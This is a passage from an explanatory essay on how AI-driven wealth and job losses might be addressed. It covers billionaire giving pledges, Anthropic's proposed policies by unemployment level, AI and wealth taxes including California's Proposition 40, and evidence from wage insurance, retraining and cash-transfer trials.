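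### How other billionaires have kept their pledges

The Giving Pledge is the best comparison to the Anthropic founders' pledge. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010, and signers can give during their lives or in their wills. Like the Anthropic pledge, it is not legally binding. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison have signed it.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group that supports higher taxes on the rich, reviewed the Giving Pledge's results in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 Americans and couples who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. Only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had fulfilled the pledge. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had fulfilled it. The institute also found that about 80% of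 the $206 billion the first signers donated had gone to private foundations, which can hold the money for decades.

The organization behind the Giving Pledge called the report misleading and said its data were incomplete. The criticism of living signers is also partly unfair, because they can still give the money away before they die or in their wills. Signers who have died are a better test, and 8 of 22 is a poor result even if a few estates were still distributing money. But we can't infer much from 22 people about what seven founders in a different industry will do.

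The survivors' wealth grew 283% over 15 years, or about 9% a year, even after their donations. To stop their fortunes from growing, they would have had to give away nearly another 9% each year. Even sincere donors who wait for a better opportunity may therefore find that their fortunes have outgrown their giving plans. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

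Some wealthy people have given their money or shares away, not merely announced that they would. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion and finished in 2020, three years before he died. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025, before the listing could make them richer.

### What a trillionaire would keep

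Suppose someone with $1 trillion gives away 80%. The remaining $200 billion is about 0.7% of a $30 trillion GDP, one third of the 2% that Amodei cites for Rockefeller's fortune. By that measure, giving is effective at reducing the concentration of wealth, because it takes the donor from well above Rockefeller's level to well below it.

But political influence may not fall by the same proportion. At a 5% return, $200 billion produces $10 billion a year, which the donor could spend without becoming any poorer. That is two thirds of the roughly $15 billion that all the candidates, parties and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections, according to the research group OpenSecrets. If the $200 billion instead grew by 7.5% a year, the rate Zucman found for the very richest people, it would be back to $1 trillion in about 22 years.

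It also matters who controls the other $800 billion. If the donor puts it into a private foundation they run, the foundation must pay out roughly 5% a year under US law. That would be $40 billion, more than four times the Gates Foundation's budget, and the donor would still decide who receives it. The donor could no longer spend the money on yachts or election campaigns, but could shape research, schools and health care more than most governments do. Power would spread much more widely if the money went directly to many people. GiveDirectly, which gives poor households cash to use as they choose, has spent months preparing for larger donations, Pollard reports.

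Giving is also too small to replace lost wages on the scale Amodei fears. If the founders' $118 billion earned 5% a year, it could pay $50,000 a year to about 118,000 people indefinitely. Half of entry-level white-collar jobs is 3.9 million jobs, even under the narrow definition used earlier. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, compensating cognitive workers would take about 9% of GDP, or $4 trillion a year, so the whole pledge would cover 11 days of payments.

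One advantage of giving away shares in an AI company is that they are worth most if AI companies end up with much of the income that workers used to earn. If Anthropic became the $30 trillion company in Amodei's footnote without issuing more shares, the founders' pledge would be worth $2.2 trillion. That would cover the $4 trillion annual transfer for less than seven months, and each founder would still keep about $80 billion.

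Another weakness of philanthropy as a remedy for concentrated power is that the people most attached to power are the least likely to give it up. If one of two equally rich trillionaires gives away 80% of their wealth and the other gives nothing, the second ends up five times as rich as the first. Only compulsory measures, such as taxes, apply to people who refuse to give.

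## Taxes and support for displaced workers

Amodei also asks employers to protect their staff and asks governments to tax the gains from AI. Employers can act without a new law, but competition limits what they can afford.

### Keeping people on the payroll

In his January essay, Amodei conceded that AI companies have only some room to steer customers toward doing more with the same staff, because any competitive company also has to serve customers who want to cut costs. In his June essay, he wrote that Anthropic always does as much as it can to help customers do more with the staff they have. Neither essay gives figures on how often such efforts succeed.

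A company that uses AI to serve more clients with the same staff can avoid layoffs, but total employment holds up only if demand grows. Suppose two accounting firms each have 100 employees and 1,000 clients, and AI doubles the number of clients each employee can serve. If one firm keeps all its staff and takes on 1,000 more clients, but no new clients enter the market, the other firm loses all its clients and has to close.

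Reassigning staff has a similar limit, since it works only if the company has other work that people do better than AI. Paying people whose work has lost its market value is harder still. Suppose an employee costs $80,000 a year and AI can do the same work for $16,000, or 20% of that, the figure in Amodei's footnote on AI revenue. A company that switches to AI and pays the former employee $50,000 a year still saves $14,000. But a startup with no former employees to pay can charge less and take the company's customers. Anthropic (2026) accepts this logic in its June policy paper and warns that a company acting alone to slow displacement would lose business to its competitors.

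In January, Amodei promised that Anthropic would share possible pathways for its own employees "in the near future". The company does not appear to have done so. The June paper contains no such pathways, and a study of Anthropic's engineers mentions only "initial steps" toward exploring internally how AI affects their work.

These measures also do little for the entry-level workers in Amodei's best-known forecast. Employers can reassign only people they have already hired, and the payroll data suggest that they have reduced junior staff mainly by hiring fewer of them.

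### Anthropic's three levels of disruption

The June paper matches US policies to three levels of unemployment. It addresses AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so it does not cover everything Amodei expects.

| Unemployment | Main measures | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier licensing, job matching | Government funds, perhaps with AI company shares for the accounts |
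| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments for people without benefits, rules on the pace of displacement | No new tax named |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps including a basic income or public stakes in AI companies, and more jobs in care and teaching | Possibly higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, or taxes on AI use or the digital sector |

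Anthropic wants governments to start on the 5% measures now because some take years to work. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would extend such accounts to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $1,310 after four years and $3,380 after 18. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

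At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that slow displacement, provided they apply to every firm. At the highest unemployment level, it would support gradually replacing benefits based on past wages with a common minimum, because it becomes harder to justify paying people according to jobs they lost years ago.

The highest trigger, unemployment at "historical peaks", is vague because it could mean 14.8%, the highest monthly rate since 1948, or roughly 25%, the usual estimate for 1933. More importantly, unemployment may rise too late. In the substantial scenario from Anthropic's economists, labor's share of income falls by almost four percentage points by 2030 while unemployment is only 4.6%. In their extreme scenario, labor's share falls by almost 15 points, but unemployment of 11.9% would not trigger the new taxes. The paper recommends that governments also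 watch wages, labor force participation and labor's share, but it sets no thresholds for them.

The delay matters most for young people. Unemployment insurance normally requires a work history, so it excludes graduates looking for a first job. Anthropic's proposal would pay them after a documented job search, but only once national unemployment reached about 10%. Even a severe shortage of first jobs would barely raise that rate.

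The paper covers support in more detail than the January essay but is more tentative about taxes. Amodei called for progressive taxation without waiting for a particular unemployment rate, whereas Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the highest level. Its candidates include a broad consumption tax but not a wealth tax. A consumption tax is not progressive by itself, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income. It could still help them overall if the government paid out the revenue in equal amounts.

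A tax on AI use remains an option, such as the 3% "token tax" that Amodei suggested in 2025. Axios wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expected. At 3%, raising $1 trillion in a year would take $33 trillion of AI revenue, more than today's US GDP. The $3 trillion of annual revenue that Amodei imagines in his essay would yield $90 billion, about 2% of the $4 trillion a year needed to compensate cognitive workers in the extreme scenario.

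### What each tax would reach

Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares in an AI company worth ten times its annual revenue, the ratio Amodei uses in his essay. The founder's share of revenue is $1 billion, and we can assume half of that is profit before tax. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, cite evidence that the richest Americans realize capital gains worth about 1.4% of their wealth each year, which would be $140 million for this founder.

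| Federal tax | Calculation | Tax per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate profits, current rate | 21% × $500 million | $105 million |
| Capital gains, current top rate | 23.8% × $140 million | $33 million |
| Capital gains, raised to 40% | 40% × $140 million | $56 million |
| Wealth, hypothetical | 1% × $10 billion | $100 million |
| AI revenue, Amodei's 2025 idea | 3% × $1 billion | $30 million |

The corporate tax applies to profits even if a company's founder never sells a share. Shareholders bear most of it, but workers may bear some through lower wages if companies invest less. The Congressional Budget Office assigns about a quarter of the tax to workers. The tax need not discourage investment if a company can deduct equipment immediately, as US law now allows. At the 21% federal rate, a $100 chip then costs $79 after tax and the company keeps 79% of what the chip earns, so the rate of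 return is the same as without the tax. However, these deductions may leave AI companies that invest heavily with little taxable profit for years.

Owners pay capital gains tax only when they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never owe tax on the earlier gain. A higher rate therefore gives them another reason to keep their shares. Boll and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of California billionaires' wealth is unrealized gains. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, paid no California income tax on their Alphabet wealth because they sold no stock and received no dividends. Counting every tax, including corporate tax, the four richest Californians paid 19.5% of their economic income from 2019 to 2025, compared with a US average of 31.4%.

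A wealth tax applies to unsold shares. The owner bears the tax, but it takes a smaller fraction of the gain when wealth grows faster. A 1% tax takes a fifth of the year's gain if wealth grows by 5%, and only a twentieth if it grows by 20%.

AI companies that compete fiercely and have thin margins must pass an AI tax on to customers, but if the companies have market power, their shareholders may pay much of it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, supports such a tax partly because taxing wages but not AI, as the government does now, rewards employers for automating. He would spend the revenue on creating jobs, whereas Amodei suggests a basic income.

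Casar's argument holds when people and AI cost nearly the same. An employer who pays a worker $100 typically owes another $7.65 in payroll tax, so AI that costs $105 is cheaper. A 3% tax would raise the price of the AI to $108.15, making the worker cheaper again. But if AI cost $20, the tax would have to exceed 400% to save the job. A small tax could raise money without saving many jobs. It would also miss companies that run free AI models on their own computers. A tax on computing power would reach them, but it would also fall on uses such as weather forecasting.

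### The California billionaire tax

Amodei's January essay criticizes "poorly designed wealth taxes" without naming one. He may have been thinking of a California proposal that supporters had filed two months earlier. Voters rejected it as Proposition 40 in November 2026. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), it would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' net worth, excluding most real estate and pensions. Ninety percent of the revenue would have gone to health care.

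The tax applied to the whole fortune, not only the part above $1 billion. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* explains that the rate rose from zero at $1.0 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. Someone whose fortune grew by $100 million across that range would have owed $55 million in tax.

Amodei had a personal interest in the outcome. An Anthropic founder living in California with the average stake of $21 billion would have owed about $1 billion in tax. The tax was due in 2027, when the founders' agreement not to sell might still have covered most of their shares. They could, however, have paid over five years at extra cost.

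Valuation was easiest for public companies, whose shares made up 65% of California billionaires' wealth. For private companies, the measure used book value plus 7.5 times average annual profit. That formula would value a startup with $20 million of book value and $10 million of average annual profit at $95 million, even if investors had just valued it at $2 billion. Boll and colleagues note that the measure required the state to use recent funding rounds where they existed. But prices in those rounds change quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, so the tax on the same stake could have been two and a half times as high three months later.

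Ball and Sutherland point out in *The Proposed California Billionaire Wealth Tax Produces Inequities and Adverse Incentives* that many private companies have no reliable accounts to put into the formula. In a survey they cite, 68% of US private firms used standard accounting rules and 60% of those had audits, so about 41% had both. The Tax Foundation warned that the state might value founders' stakes by their voting power. A founder with 3% of a $100 billion company's shares and 30% of its votes could then owe $1.5 billion, half the value of the stake. Boll and colleagues cite a paper by the measure's supporters that calls this concern a misunderstanding.

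To stop people from moving away, the measure applied to anyone who was living in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote. Page and Brin, who held almost a quarter of the state's billionaire wealth, had started moving before that date. The courts might have had to decide whether they still owed the tax, and the California Budget & Policy Center expected lawsuits over the backdating.

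Relocation was also the main reason revenue estimates differed. Boll and colleagues, one of whom had advised on the measure, expected it to raise about $100 billion. In *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, researchers at the Hoover Institution estimated that it would raise $40 billion, but that the state would have a net loss of $24.7 billion after subtracting the future income tax that people who left would no longer pay. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports another Hoover estimate of $30 billion in revenue and a net loss of $38.9 billion.

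That last estimate implies about $69 billion of lost income tax. Boll and colleagues estimate that all California billionaires together pay $3.2 billion in income tax a year, so the loss would equal more than 21 years of their payments. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year and to collect tens of billions from the tax. On those figures, California would have had a net gain for decades. The loss would be much larger only if nearly all the billionaires left or if they paid far more income tax than Boll and colleagues estimate.

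A tax on existing wealth cannot change how people earned it, but they may expect the state to tax them again. Ball and Sutherland argue that this expectation could push billionaires to leave or to choose investments that are harder to tax. The tax could also force founders to sell shares and lose control of their companies. Newsweek reports that Mark Zuckerberg avoided this problem by agreeing to stay in California for eight years in exchange for nonvoting Meta shares that he could sell to pay the tax.

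Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.9% to 47.1% in an incomplete count. They also approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) reports that Proposition 42 led by 2.6 points with 96% of votes counted. The main committee opposing Proposition 40 also backed Proposition 42 and raised more than $333 million. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), but supporters of any new wealth tax would first have to overturn the ban.

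This result weakens Amodei's warning that billionaires who do not support a good tax will get a bad one. Billionaires in California defeated the tax and won protection against the next one. Yet LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes. An income tax, however, falls mainly on highly paid professionals and people who sell assets, and largely misses founders who keep their shares.

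A federal tax would be harder to escape because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The government could also collect a wealth tax in shares. A 5% tax would take 5% of a founder's shares whatever their price, so nobody would have to value the company or sell anything. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders have discussed a public stake in AI companies. But a public stake would give the government a direct financial interest in the companies' profits, and Amodei already worries that the interests of the government and the companies are too closely tied.

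### Trials of wage insurance, retraining and cash

When people lose a job and take a worse-paid one, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program, which helped people who lost jobs to foreign competition, offered workers aged 50 and over half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers on either side of the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. It raised total earnings over four years by about $18,000, mainly because people returned to work sooner.

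The June policy paper cites this study as evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising income tax revenue. It also notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. The Canadian trial offered randomly selected displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they quickly found a full-time job, but the offer had only a small effect on employment.

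Results for retraining vary widely by program. In the late 1980s, the National JTPA Study randomly selected which of about 20,000 applicants could get federal training and job search help. Over 30 months, access raised earnings by roughly 10% for women and 5% for men, but did not help young people. Programs that train people for specific employers or industries have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found earnings gains of 12 to 34%. These programs screened applicants first, so the results may not apply to everyone who loses a job. One of the most successful, Per Scholas, trained people for entry-level computer support, the kind of work AI may take over.

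OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, ran the largest recent US cash trial. From 2020 to 2023, it gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. In the first published analysis, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that those who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. They earned about $1,500 a year less, but the payments still left them almost $10,000 a year better off than the comparison group. They did not find noticeably better jobs.

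### From small trials to mass displacement

A trial can overstate how many jobs a program creates, because the people it helps may take jobs from others. Suppose 100 people compete for 60 jobs, and training gets ten of them hired. The other 90 compete for the remaining 50 jobs, and 56% of them find one. A trial would show that training raised the chance of employment by 44 percentage points, but the number of jobs would still be 60.

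Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested whether helping some job seekers find work hurts others' chances. They varied the share of young, educated job seekers who received help in each of 235 areas in France. People who received help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. The program had very little net benefit. Its participants closely resemble the young graduates in Amodei's forecast.

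Wage insurance has the same weakness, because it pays only people who find another job. It might also cost much more if AI pushed wages down across many occupations. Someone whose pay fell from $80,000 to $30,000 would need $25,000 a year to recover half the loss, far above the old program's limit. Retraining takes months or years, and a general labor substitute might be able to do the new job by then.

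Evidence on income support may apply better to job losses from AI. The June paper cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic, when longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. If AI left few jobs, it would matter even less if payments led people to work less. But the OpenResearch payments supplemented wages, and $12,000 a year would not replace an office salary. Paying that amount to roughly 270 million US adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP. A trial with 1,000 recipients cannot show how people would respond to the taxes needed to fund the payments, or how much landlords would raise rents if every tenant received them.
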